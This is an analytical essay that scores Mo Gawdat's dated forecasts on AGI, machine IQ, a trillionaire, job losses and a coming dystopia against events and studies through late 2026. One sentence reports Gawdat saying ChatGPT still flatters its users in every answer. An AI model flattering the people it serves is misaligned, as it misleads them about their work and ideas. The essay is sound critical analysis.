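# Mo Gawdat's dated AI predictions, scored against events and against his critics

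## What Gawdat predicted and how to score it

Mohammad "Mo" Gawdat (born 1967) is an Egyptian author and former technology executive who writes and speaks about the future of AI. He studied civil engineering at Ain Shams University, then joined IBM Egypt as a systems engineer and later moved into sales. According to *Mo Gawdat*, a speaker biography on bbforum.co, he spent a total of 27 years at IBM, NCR, Microsoft and Google. He joined Google in 2007 and was vice president for emerging markets, then chief business officer of Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects such as self-driving cars. His critics dispute how far that career qualifies him to forecast AI. His first book, *Solve for Happy* (2017), was about happiness, and *Scary Smart* (2021) was about AI. Since then he has made many of his forecasts in long podcast interviews.

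Many of those forecasts name a year. They cover when machines will surpass people, how many jobs will be lost, and a period of social harm, starting in 2027, that he calls a "short-term dystopia". As of 6 December 2026, some of the dates have passed and others are close, so we can start checking the forecasts.

### Where the predictions come from

The earliest main source is *Scary Smart*, which Gawdat wrote in 2020. Its argument includes three "inevitables": nobody will stop AI, AI will become far more intelligent than people, and bad things will happen.

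In June 2023 he explained the book to Steven Bartlett on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. The Singju Post published a transcript. Asked why the subject mattered, Gawdat said the change was imminent and that he meant "2025, 2026", not 2040. He also repeated the book's forecast that AI would be a billion times smarter than people by 2045.

He returned to the podcast in August 2025, and The Singju Post (2025) transcribed that conversation too. In 2023 he had still thought that people could alter the course of events. By August 2025 he thought a period of dystopia was unavoidable, though he expected a utopia after it. He appeared on the podcast again in June 2026.

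The most recent source is a talk Gawdat gave in Barcelona in September 2026, at a conference for IT executives. *Info-Tech LIVE Barcelona 2026* (Info-Tech Research Group, 2025) lists the conference for 22 and 23 September. Gawdat told the audience that the world would be unrecognisable by the end of 2027, and the Greek reporter Βλαχάκης summarised the talk for Techblog in *Mo Gawdat* (2026).

### Why the recorded words matter

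Most people encounter these forecasts as headlines, which are poor evidence of what Gawdat said. The title of the August 2025 episode, "The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!", omits two details that matter for scoring. In the conversation, Gawdat gave a range of 12 to 15 years and put the "beginning of the slope" in 2027.

Interviewers add their own wording. When Bartlett described the coming years as an "AI dystopia", Gawdat corrected him, saying he meant a "human-induced dystopia using AI", which is a different claim and needs different evidence. A Thought Economics interview about *Scary Smart* opens with the statement that AI will be a billion times more intelligent than humans by 2049, but Gawdat gave Bartlett the date 2045 and credited it to the same book. The interviewer wrote the 2049 statement, so it counts as Gawdat's only if it also appears in the book.

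Transcripts are better, but they contain mistakes. The August 2025 transcript gives the physicist Max Tegmark's name as "Max Tedmar", and a similar error in a number would change a score. When a verdict depends on a single word or figure, the scorer should check the audio. The Barcelona talk needs even more caution because Βλαχάκης paraphrased it in Greek, and "unrecognisable" is an English translation of that paraphrase. The article is decent evidence that Gawdat named the end of 2027, but weak evidence that he used the word "unrecognisable".

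### The procedure

Anyone can repeat the scoring with five steps.

1. Find the earliest wording, in print or on a recording, and note its date. Forecasters can shift a prediction as its deadline approaches, and they tend to remember their hits. (In August 2025 Gawdat called his own book "shockingly accurate".) If he later changes the date, the new version is a new claim and the old one keeps its own verdict.
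2. Separate the parts. If one half of a sentence could be true while the other half is false, score the halves separately.
3. Fix the date and the resolution criterion, meaning the observation that would settle the claim. Turn relative dates into calendar dates, so that "three to five years" in August 2025 becomes August 2028 to August 2030, and treat the end of a range as the deadline. Write the criterion down before looking at the evidence. Where the outcome is already famous, write it from his words alone.
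4. Set the baseline, which is what an informed person would already have expected on the day he spoke. Earlier published forecasts are the best guide to it.
5. Assign a verdict, and say next to it whether the claim went beyond the baseline.

There are five possible verdicts:

- Came true: events met the criterion by the deadline.
- Partly true: events met some of the criterion by the deadline, or met it on a clearly smaller scale than he described.
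- Failed: the deadline passed and events did not meet the criterion, or the predicted event became impossible before then.
- Not yet due: the deadline lies ahead and the matter is still open.
- Cannot be scored: the claim has no date, or nobody can extract a criterion from it, or the public evidence is too thin to apply one. This covers unfalsifiable claims, which are worded so that no outcome would count against them.

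The baseline determines how much credit a prediction earns, but does not change the verdict on it. Someone who predicts in spring that shops will be busy in December will be right, but will have shown no forecasting skill.

Strict scoring is reasonable even for a podcast, because Gawdat invites precision himself. When asked how long the dystopia would last, he answered that he counts it "exactly as 12 to 15 years". Loose scoring would also let a generous enough listener match almost any vague forecast to some later event. Still, people exaggerate when they talk, which is a reason to choose the fairer of two plausible readings.

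### The trillionaire guarantee, worked through

In August 2025, while describing a world in which almost everyone lives on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government, Gawdat said that the world would start to see a trillionaire before 2030. He added, "I can guarantee you that someone will be a trillionaire." This would be "a new Elon Musk or Larry Ellison", who would become one "because of AI investments". The prediction includes an event, a person and a cause, and each could be right without the others.

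A fair criterion for the event is that a recognised wealth index or a major news outlet puts one named person's fortune at $1 trillion or more on at least one day before 1 January 2030. The fortune has to be publicly reported because Gawdat also said, alongside the forecast, that "there are many trillionaires in the world today" whose identities nobody knows. If hidden fortunes counted, his forecast would have been true before he made it, and nobody could check it.

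Musk met the criterion on 12 June 2026, when his rocket company SpaceX began trading on the stock market. CBS News' *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO* reported that he was the first trillionaire, "at least on paper". Before the flotation, Musk was worth an estimated $813 billion. SpaceX had priced its shares at $135, and they opened at $150, which took his fortune to almost $1.05 trillion, according to the South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk becomes world’s first trillionaire after SpaceX IPO* (2026). Betz and Revell's *SpaceX makes historic debut; Musk solidifies status as world’s first trillionaire* (2026) put his fortune at about $1.1 trillion.

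Less than two weeks later, Musk's fortune was back under $1 trillion on the Bloomberg Billionaires Index, Compton (2026) reported in *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune*. Young (2026), in *Elon Musk loses his trillionaire crown as SpaceX and Tesla shares slide*, gave the reduced figure as $957 billion. Gawdat's prediction still came true, about three and a half years before his deadline, because he said that someone would be a trillionaire and did not say for how long. The drop does count against his further claim that the trillionaire would have enough money "to buy everything", since a fortune that depends on two share prices is far from that much cash.

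Who the trillionaire would be is harder to score. Gawdat predicted a new Elon Musk, so Musk himself does not count. If Gawdat meant the first trillionaire, he got the person wrong, and his next sentence, about what "that trillionaire" would own, suggests that he had a single figure in mind. But his words do not strictly require the newcomer to be first, and one could still become a trillionaire before the end of 2029. On that fairer reading, this part cannot be scored yet.

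Whether Musk became a trillionaire "because of AI investments" depends on which of two reasonable tests is used, and they can give opposite answers. The first is whether AI supplied most of his fortune, which looks doubtful because Betz and Revell describe SpaceX as a rocket and satellite company. The second is whether he would have stayed below $1 trillion without his AI holdings. This test is much easier to pass, since his fortune was $1.05 trillion and a stake in AI worth more than $50 billion would be enough. SpaceX does have an AI business, and the South China Morning Post tagged its story with the name of xAI, Musk's AI company. Gawdat's wording fits both tests equally well, and none of these news reports divides the fortune between rockets, satellites, cars and AI. The cause therefore cannot be scored, although a valuation of SpaceX by line of business could change that.

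In January 2024 the charity Oxfam forecast that the world would have its first trillionaire within a decade. That September, Informa Connect Academy, a training company, forecast that Musk would become one by 2027. Gawdat made his prediction eleven months later, named no one and allowed until the end of 2029. An informed listener would already have thought a trillionaire likely by then, so his correct prediction earns little credit. The distinctive parts of his prediction were the newcomer and the role of AI, and neither has been borne out so far.

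| Part of the claim | Verdict at 6 December 2026 | Beyond the baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone becomes a trillionaire before 2030 | Came true | Hardly |
| The person is "a new Elon Musk or Larry Ellison" | Not yet due | Yes, if it happens |
| AI investments are the cause | Cannot be scored | Yes, if anyone can show it |

### Why the Brier score rarely applies

Researchers who study forecasting often use a numerical measure instead of verbal verdicts. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

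Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The formula needs a probability, and Gawdat seldom gives one. He says things will happen, could happen, or are just around the corner. A scorer could convert such phrases into percentages, but would then be grading their own interpretation. "Guarantee" is one of the few words he uses that implies an obvious number. If it means 100%, the trillionaire forecast scores (1 − 1)² = 0, a perfect result. It would have scored 1, the worst possible result, if nobody had reached a trillion dollars by the deadline.

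There are two reasons not to make much of that zero. The first is again the baseline. An informed person in August 2025 might have put the chance of a trillionaire before 2030 at 80% (an invented figure). That person would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, so Gawdat did better by 0.04 on a scale that runs to 1. If that estimate had been 20%, the gap would have been 0.64 and his forecast would have been impressive.

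The other is that a single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is knowledgeable or just overconfident. Over many forecasts, the Brier score penalises overconfidence. If events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21 on them, while one who guarantees every one averages 0.30. We would need many guarantees from Gawdat to tell which kind of forecaster he is, and he has not made enough. It is also unclear whether he meant this one as 100%. Shortly afterwards, when Bartlett asked how he could be so sure that new jobs would not replace the lost ones, he replied, "I am not sure about anything." He then called the idea of replacement jobs "100% crap".

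### Claims to be scored

The same five steps apply to the claims below. The due dates convert his relative dates into calendar ones.

| Claim in brief | Said | Due |
|---|---|---|
| AI "a billion times smarter than us" | June 2023, credited to *Scary Smart* (2021) | 2045 |
| AI will "redefine the way the world is" | June 2023 | 2025 to 2026 |
| AI with ten times Einstein's intelligence "could be a few months away" | June 2023 | Late 2023 or 2024 |
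| Immediate risks are "three, four years away" | June 2023 | 2026 to 2027 |
| "Escalating signs" of dystopia | August 2025 | 2026 |
| A "clear slip" into dystopia | August 2025 | 2027 |
| The dystopia lasts 12 to 15 years | August 2025 | 2039 to 2042, counting from 2027 |
| Robots can replace human physical strength | August 2025 | August 2028 to August 2030 |
| "Humans will have no jobs" | August 2025 | No date given |
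| An "explosion" of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own | September 2026 | September 2027 at the latest |
| The world is unrecognisable | September 2026 | End of 2027 |

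## Checking his dates for machine intelligence

### AGI by 2026 or 2027

Gawdat's most important date is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly all mental work. In The Diary of a CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), he told Bartlett that in 2023 he had predicted AGI for 2027, and that he now believed it would be "2026, latest". His claim about the 2023 prediction needs a recording from that year to confirm it.

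On Hala Taha's podcast *Young and Profiting* that year, Gawdat said, "Most scientists will say it's 2029. I say it's 2027 or earlier." So he remembered the date correctly. But later in the August 2025 conversation, he told Bartlett, "I've always said AGI is 25-26." Those years fall inside "2027 or earlier", but he had not always said them. That leaves two claims to score, one due by 31 December 2027 and the other by 31 December 2026.

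Both were bolder than he made them sound. Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's main AI laboratory, thought human-level AI might be only a few years off, but that experts' estimates ranged from a few years to a few decades. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022, their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2059. Gawdat was wrong about what most scientists would say, which made his own date look closer to their forecasts than it was.

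Sources differ on what Gawdat said about AGI in his June 2026 appearance. According to the publicity for The Diary of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), he explains "why AGI has already arrived". According to summaries.pages.dev's *Tech Whistleblower*, a summary of the same episode, he expects it by the end of 2027. Neither is a record of his words, and the summary is especially weak evidence because it misidentifies Bartlett as a former Google executive and attributes to him what look like Gawdat's forecasts. Only the recording can settle the matter, but Gawdat may well have said both things, as he did in August 2025, when he set his 2026 deadline and then told Bartlett that "my AGI has already happened". Even if he did name the end of 2027 in June, that would not support his 2026 prediction.

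He can say both because he uses the term in several senses. With Taha, AGI had to be "capable of doing everything humans do better than humans". By August 2025 he was comparing AI only with himself: "AI is smarter than me in everything." Βλαχάκης reported that in Barcelona in September 2026 Gawdat called waiting for AGI the biggest mistake, since most applications need only a machine that outperforms the average colleague, and machines already do that. He offered this as business advice, not as a definition, but the standard he talks about has still dropped as his predicted date has approached.

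The August 2025 version can't be used for scoring, because only Gawdat can judge it and, by his own account, it was already true when he gave the deadline. He also contradicted it in the same conversation by implying that he could still write a smarter book than an AI could, though not for many more years.

The 2023 version has the opposite problem, because "everything humans do" includes manual work such as plumbing. Gawdat told Bartlett in August 2025 that robots would need four to five years, until 2029 or 2030, to replace manual labour as effectively as AI was then replacing mental labour. That is too late for his AGI date to hold under his original definition.

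The debatable case is mental work alone, where the evidence from late 2026 is strong. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and compares the model with tests that researchers have proposed. One is ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%. It also needed fewer actions than the median human.

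The higher score seems the fairer one to compare with people, who do not forget their reasoning between moves. But the 37-point gap calls for caution, because the surrounding software can determine whether the same model looks mediocre or nearly perfect. A test of exploration and planning also covers only part of mental work. In Barcelona, Gawdat himself listed some shortcomings, saying that ChatGPT still flatters its users in every answer and that companies have few real applications for AI agents. He blamed immature interfaces and expected the public to catch up with insiders in about a year.

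Informed people disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. *Chapter 8 AGI-ism* (Duignan, 2026) cites a *Nature* article, from six months before the statements about Astra, that considered the problem of creating AGI solved. But Hassabis speaks of a "precious window before AGI arrives" in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. Huang and Brockman are poor witnesses because, as Gawdat told the Barcelona audience, talk of AGI mainly serves company valuations.

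The deadline for the 2026 claim is 25 days away, so the claim can't formally be scored yet unless its criterion has already been met. The table gives the verdict it will receive if nothing changes by then.

| What counts as AGI | Verdict on "2026, latest" if nothing changes |
|---|---|
| Smarter than Gawdat "in everything" | Cannot be scored |
| Better than the average colleague, task by task | Came true |
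| Matches or beats people at nearly all mental work | Partly true |
| Does everything humans do, better than humans | Failed |

The third row is the one to use because it follows the ordinary meaning of the term without requiring robots that can do manual work such as plumbing. A "partly true" there would still be a good result for a forecast that most researchers in 2023 would have thought far too early. The deadline for the 2027 claim is still a year away.

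### An IQ of 1,600

In a June 2023 episode of The Diary of a CEO, *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, Gawdat put ChatGPT's IQ at 155, Einstein's at 160 and the smartest living human's at about 210. He said GPT-4 was ten times smarter than GPT-3.5, the model before it. If the next model improved as much, he said, it would have an IQ of 1,600, which "could be a few months away".

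The figure of 155 probably came from the psychologist Eka Roivainen, who gave ChatGPT only the verbal parts of a standard adult intelligence test and described the result in *Scientific American* in March 2023. Roivainen also found that the chatbot could not work out who the father of Sebastian's children was.

The 1,600 has a deeper problem. An IQ score tells you where someone ranks among other people. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. The number of standard deviations above average is therefore

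z = (IQ − 100) / 15

For a score of 155, z is about 3.7, which roughly one person in 8,000 reaches. For 1,600, z is 100. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in 10²¹⁷⁴ would score that high, and only about 10¹⁰ people are alive. The highest score among them would be about 195, which is below even Gawdat's figure of 210.

"Ten times" has no meaning on such a scale either, because its zero point is arbitrary. If test makers had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, Einstein, at four standard deviations above average, would score 900. Ten times that is 9,000, which converts to an IQ of 1,375, whereas multiplying his IQ of 160 by ten gives 1,600. Gawdat's multiplication also gives an absurd result when run backwards. If GPT-4 had an IQ of 155 and was ten times smarter than GPT-3.5, then GPT-3.5, which could write a passable essay, had an IQ of 15.5.

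On Taha's podcast he reached 1,500 differently, by assuming that the tenfold jump would "repeat twice" within 18 to 24 months. But two such jumps from 155 would give 15,500. He does not seem to have worked the figures out, and treating them as the output of a model would be a mistake.

The timing can be scored. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about 26 months after Gawdat said it could be within a few months. In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the problems in a test of repairing real software, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 69.1% for o3, released four months before GPT-5. So the new model was far better than the GPT-4 generation and slightly better than its immediate predecessor.

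Gawdat's figure of an IQ of 1,600 cannot be scored, but he also gave a test that does not depend on IQ. If something were ten times Einstein, he said, "we will have no idea what it's talking about". People could understand the chatbots of 2024, so his forecast of a machine beyond Einstein within months failed, though his "could be" softens the failure a little.

The larger numbers he used in August 2025 can't be checked either. He told Bartlett that he was borrowing 50 to 80 IQ points from his AI tools, and imagined borrowing 4,000 "in three years time". That would take someone with an IQ of 100 to 4,100, or 267 standard deviations above average. He defended such sums by saying that IQ is "exponential", so that the last 50 points are bigger than all the rest. Higher scores do get rarer very quickly, but rarity doesn't measure the amount of intelligence. Later in the conversation he mentioned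 AIs with an IQ of 60,000, but gave no date. By June 2026, in publicity for The Diary of a CEO, the boost was 400 points, a tenth of the 4,000 he had imagined in 2025.

The idea behind Gawdat's figure of 4,000 is reasonable. He argued that if everyone can borrow that much intelligence, a natural advantage of 20 or 30 points stops mattering. Researchers could test that without assigning IQ scores to machines, by giving strong and weak performers the same AI and measuring whether the gap between them closes. His prediction would have until August 2028 to come true.

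### A billion times smarter

Gawdat gave both Taha and Bartlett the date 2045 for this claim, so 2045 counts as his date even if *Scary Smart* gives 2049, as its publicity does. He told Taha that 2045 was his own prediction and that of "many other computer scientists".

One of those is surely Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, whom Gawdat mentioned on the same podcast. Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world beyond recognition, would begin in 2045. He still held to that date in *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. His book also contains the billion figure and gives 2029 as the year machines reach human level, which *Scary Smart* repeats as the year they overtake people. An informed person in 2021 could have found the main dates in a 16-year-old book, so Gawdat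 would deserve little credit even if they proved right.

Kurzweil specified that he was comparing the computing power of machines with that of all humanity. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which makes 10²⁶ for ten billion people. He projected that the computers built in 2045 would together perform about 10³⁵, a billion times as many. In his version, Gawdat says "a billion times smarter than us" without giving a unit.

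If AI matched people in 2029, its intelligence would have to double every 8 months to reach a billion times that level by 2049. A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion), and AI would have 240 months to complete them. To get there by 2045, it would have 192 months and need a doubling every 6.4 months.

Some things in AI have grown at about that pace. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year, doubling every five or six months. METR, which tests AI systems, found in 2025 that the length of software task these systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Both quantities have a true zero, so a billionfold increase in either would be meaningful.

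The trend would be hard to sustain for 30 doublings. Computing per dollar doubles roughly every two years as chips improve, which would account for ten of the doublings by 2049. The other 20, a factor of about a million, would have to come from higher spending. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A million times that is $100 trillion, nearly what the world economy produces in a year. This estimate is rough, and better algorithms could replace much of the spending, but it is a reason to doubt that anyone can simply extend the trend.

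Even a billionfold increase in computing would not make an AI a billion times smarter, since a model's performance improves much more slowly than the computing used. On METR's measure, a billionfold increase from a one-hour task is about 30 doublings, or 120,000 years of work, which is hard to compare with any human performance. Unless Gawdat says what he would measure, the claim cannot be scored for either year, even after the deadline passes.

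### Discoveries and synthetic video

In June 2023 Gawdat told Bartlett that ChatGPT and similar models could only rearrange what people had already written, but that "very soon they'll come up with things we've never found out". A fair test is whether, by June 2025, a system built on a language model had produced a result that experts accept as new.

Six months later, in December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described FunSearch in *Nature*. FunSearch pairs a language model that writes short programs with a checker that runs and scores them, and feeds the best ones back to the model to improve. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the most points one can choose from a grid three points wide in every dimension without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

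The claim came true, and Gawdat deserves some credit beyond the baseline. Informed people already knew that AI could make discoveries, because DeepMind's AlphaTensor had found new ways to multiply matrices in 2022. But DeepMind had trained AlphaTensor specifically for that work, and in mid-2023 many people doubted that a general language model could do anything similar. That doubt now looks mistaken. By 2026 AI systems were settling problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and Gawdat could point his Barcelona audience to mathematical results that most of them had not noticed.

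He also got a more modest forecast right. He told Taha in 2023 that "by next year" anyone could easily make an Instagram video with no human in front of the camera. OpenAI demonstrated its video generator Sora in February 2024 and released it to subscribers that December. However, companies were already selling synthetic presenters when he spoke.

### AI that builds AI

By August 2025 Gawdat was more concerned about what he called self-evolving AI than about AGI. He reasoned that a company wants its best engineer to design its next model, so once that engineer is an AI, the company will give it the job and competitors will have to do the same. Soon, he said, the force behind each new AI would no longer be "a human brain".

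His example was AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind had announced that May. He thought it had improved Google's AI infrastructure by about 8%, but asked Bartlett not to quote him on the number. Google reported that AlphaEvolve had recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources, less than a tenth of his figure. It had also sped up one component used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut overall training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so an AI did help to speed up the training of its own successors.

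AI had not taken over the job of building AI, though. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the changes, and the best versions go into the next round. People choose the problem and write the tests. Gawdat was right that AI helps to build AI, but this was already public knowledge when he said it, so he gets no credit for forecasting it. His claim that human brains would drop out of the process has no date beyond "very quickly", so it cannot be scored.

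Events have since moved closer to his prediction. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research, with people still doing the rest. That is far more than trimming 1% from a training run.

In Barcelona he came closer to a checkable claim. He said the most important part of the coming "explosion" of agents would be teams of 20 or 1,000 working on one problem for days or weeks. The most critical problem people give them is recursive self-improvement, in which models examine and improve themselves at an increasing rate. He said the explosion would come within a year, so the prediction is not yet due. A suitable test would be whether a laboratory shows by September 2027 that agents have designed and trained a model better than its predecessor without human engineers making the technical decisions.

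## Checking his predictions of job losses and a dystopia from 2027

### Three claims from June 2023

The deadline for Gawdat's clearest prediction about work has passed. In June 2023 he told Bartlett on The Diary of a CEO that countries would need a universal basic income sooner than people thought. "I expect that there will be furlough with AI within the next year," he said, comparing it with furlough during Covid.

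During the pandemic the British government paid 80% of the wages of staff whose employers had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month. By that standard, Gawdat was right if, by the end of June 2024, at least one national government was running a similar scheme for people whose work AI had taken over.

No government was doing this. Ireland was giving 2,000 artists a basic income of €325 a week, but it had set up that trial in 2022, before ChatGPT, to help the arts recover from the pandemic. For about a century, Germany has topped up the pay of workers on short hours. The prediction failed, and a success would have been hard to miss, because a government cannot pay wages on that scale without a law and a budget. Few people in 2023 expected anything of the kind, so he would have earned a lot of credit for being right. Furlough came up again in his June 2026 appearance on The Diary of a CEO, according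 to the written summary of the episode, but this time as something governments ought to prepare.

His forecast that AI would "redefine the way the world is" by 2025 or 2026 cannot be scored, because he named no event to check. A programmer who no longer types code might agree that it has happened, while a bus driver might not. If anything, his Barcelona forecast of an unrecognisable world counts against it, since that sounds like much the same prediction with a later date.

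He also said in June 2023 that mass job losses were about to happen: "It may take a year. It may take seven." That gives him until June 2030, so the prediction is not yet due. But he put no number on "mass", and he added that the timing didn't matter. His most useful detail for scoring was that AI would replace whole categories of jobs. In 2030 a scorer could check whether any large occupation has lost half its workers to AI, but the scorer would have to choose that threshold, and a different one could reverse the verdict.

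### How many jobs, and by when

Gawdat called the idea of replacement jobs "100% crap" in August 2025, just after Bartlett had asked him about the next ten years, so the claim's deadline is August 2035.

Bartlett objected that when steam power became cheaper, people found so many new uses for it that the coal industry grew. Gawdat challenged him to name one future job that an AI or a robot could not do, and Bartlett offered his girlfriend's breathwork retreats. Gawdat accepted the example but asked who her customers were. They are people such as accountants, who pay for a retreat out of their wages. Breathwork teachers would lose those customers if accountants, who far outnumber them, lost their jobs.

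Gawdat's argument is better than the insult suggests, because it answers the usual reply by pointing out that new services need buyers. But it is incomplete. If a company saves money by replacing its accountants, its customers or owners get the savings, through lower prices or higher profits, and can spend them. Gawdat would presumably answer that the owners of AI will keep most of the money. His challenge to name a job is weaker still, because hardly anyone in 1990 could have named "social media manager". Later in the conversation on The Diary of a CEO, Bartlett asked whether displaced workers would move into other roles. Gawdat replied, "I don't know what those roles are," which is a much more modest claim than saying that they won't exist.

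Gawdat was going against informed opinion. *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, a World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,000 large employers published in January 2025, projected that AI and related information technology would create 11 million jobs by 2030 and displace 9 million. Employers' guesses are not strong evidence, but they show that Gawdat would deserve credit if he turned out to be right.

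His best-known figure cannot be scored. He said that "10, 20, 30, 40, 50%" of software developers, graphic designers, online marketers and assistants would be out of a job in some sectors, but he gave no year, and the top of the range is five times the bottom. He came closer to a checkable claim elsewhere in the conversation, when he urged people such as paralegals, graphic designers and call centre agents to warn their governments and suggested they say, "It looks like half of those jobs are being replaced already." That describes August 2025, so there is no need to wait to check it.

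Gawdat often supports these figures with his own company, Emma.love, which uses AI to bring people together. In August 2025 he said it would once have needed 350 developers. In the June 2026 summary, it replaces 100 employees with computing, and Βλαχάκης reported that in Barcelona the number was about 400 engineers working for four years. The figures may measure slightly different things, but the company never employed these people, so none of them lost a job. If AI does reduce employment in this way, the effect should appear first as fewer advertised jobs, and the people hurt would be those looking for their first job.

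In the publicity for the June 2026 episode, the prediction is that 30% of jobs will be gone by 2027. In The Diary of a CEO's summary, it is 30% of jobs in certain sectors, such as call centres and graphic design, by 2028, which is a much smaller claim. Thirty per cent of all jobs would be nearly 50 million in the United States alone. By comparison, American employers cut about 22 million jobs, or 14%, when the pandemic closed much of the economy between February and April 2020, and many of those jobs came back within months.

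The narrower version is more likely to be his, because it fits what he had said ten months earlier and publicity writers have a reason to drop a phrase like "certain sectors". The summary is too unreliable to prove this without the recording. Neither version is due yet. The summary also describes software engineers as still "hot property", with demand for them eroding in two to five years. In August 2025, developers came first in his list of people about to lose their jobs. If the summary is right, he has since moved them to the end of that list.

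His forecast that robots will be able to replace manual work is not due until August 2030. He expected the job losses to come even later, because the robots would first have to be manufactured, and he agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that plumbing was a good trade to learn "for a while".

### What has happened to employment

Call centres are the best place to test his predictions of job losses, because he keeps naming them and chatbots do much of the work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) reported that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It found that employment had grown for more than ten years before the decline, which began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Revelio is a workforce data firm that draws on sources such as online professional profiles.

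This evidence supports the direction of Gawdat's forecast but not its size. A fall of 5.3% is about half of even his lowest figure, and far too small to fit the suggestion that half of these jobs were already going in August 2025. Gawdat's example that day was a call centre that cuts its staff from 2,000 to 1,800. He admitted to making the number up, but at 10% it was much closer than his serious estimates. To reach 30% below the peak by the end of 2028, call centres would have to lose about 11 percentage points a year, compared with fewer than two so far. That could happen if companies suddenly came to trust AI with whole conversations, but the trend does not imply it.

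Revelio also followed people who left. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. So many of them did find other roles, which Gawdat had doubted would exist. But AI had not created most of these jobs, and the lower pay is what he would expect if more people were competing for them.

In the Philippines, one of the world's largest suppliers of call centre work, the industry is still growing. Its trade association says contact centres and other outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times (2026) in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* The association has an interest in reporting growth, and its count includes back-office work. Even so, the two findings are compatible, because a bank that wants to save money can replace agents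 in Ohio with a chatbot, with agents in Manila, or with both.

Across the wider economy, the effects are small and fall mainly on the young. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect on either, and ruled out average changes larger than 1%. Its data ended in 2024, when the tools were much weaker than they are now.

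*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found something closer to what Gawdat describes. It used American payroll records to compare occupations whose work AI can largely do with other occupations, allowing for changes that affected a whole company. Since late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the rest, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held up. Employment among the youngest software developers had fallen nearly 20% from its peak, which is within Gawdat's range, but his prediction was about "all developers".

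A 2026 study had similar results. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, used the main US household survey to compare workers whose tasks people already give to AI (the exposed group) with workers whose tasks they don't. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the exposed group, and their method would have detected a rise from 3% to 6%. However, people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation. That result was barely statistically significant, but it matches the payroll study and is what one would expect if companies behaved like Emma.love.

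Unemployment figures can also miss some of the harm. A graduate who gives up on design and works in a shop counts as employed, and so does a paralegal who takes a pay cut. Still, if AI had put even 10% of the people in these professions out of work, it would be hard to explain why so little of that loss showed up in three different kinds of data.

By September 2026 Gawdat seemed to accept this. According to Βλαχάκης, he told the Barcelona conference that jobs were not disappearing in the way reported in headlines. He said AI had so far replaced mainly call centre workers, and that several of the companies that replaced them had lost money and customers and brought people back. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, reversed 45 job cuts in August 2025 after its new voice bot failed to reduce the number of calls its staff had to handle. Gawdat summarised the evidence fairly, even though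 it counts against his forecasts, but he didn't withdraw them. He thinks the public is about a year behind the people who build AI, which moves the test of his forecasts to late 2027.

### The dystopia and its causes

Gawdat's forecast of a dystopia covers much more than jobs. He uses the acronym FACE RIPS for the things whose meaning he expects to change: freedom, accountability, human connection, economics, reality, innovation and power. He also mentioned equality, which seems to share the E with economics, and he never explained the S on The Diary of a CEO.

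He traced the dystopia to a race for power, in which companies and countries compete to build the best AI and none can risk stopping. He expected whoever owns the winning systems to become extraordinarily rich and powerful. At the same time, cheap technology gives weak groups new ways to hurt strong ones. His example was the Houthis in Yemen, who can use a $3,000 drone to attack a warship worth hundreds of millions. He argued that people at the top feel threatened by this and turn to surveillance and control, and everyone loses freedom.

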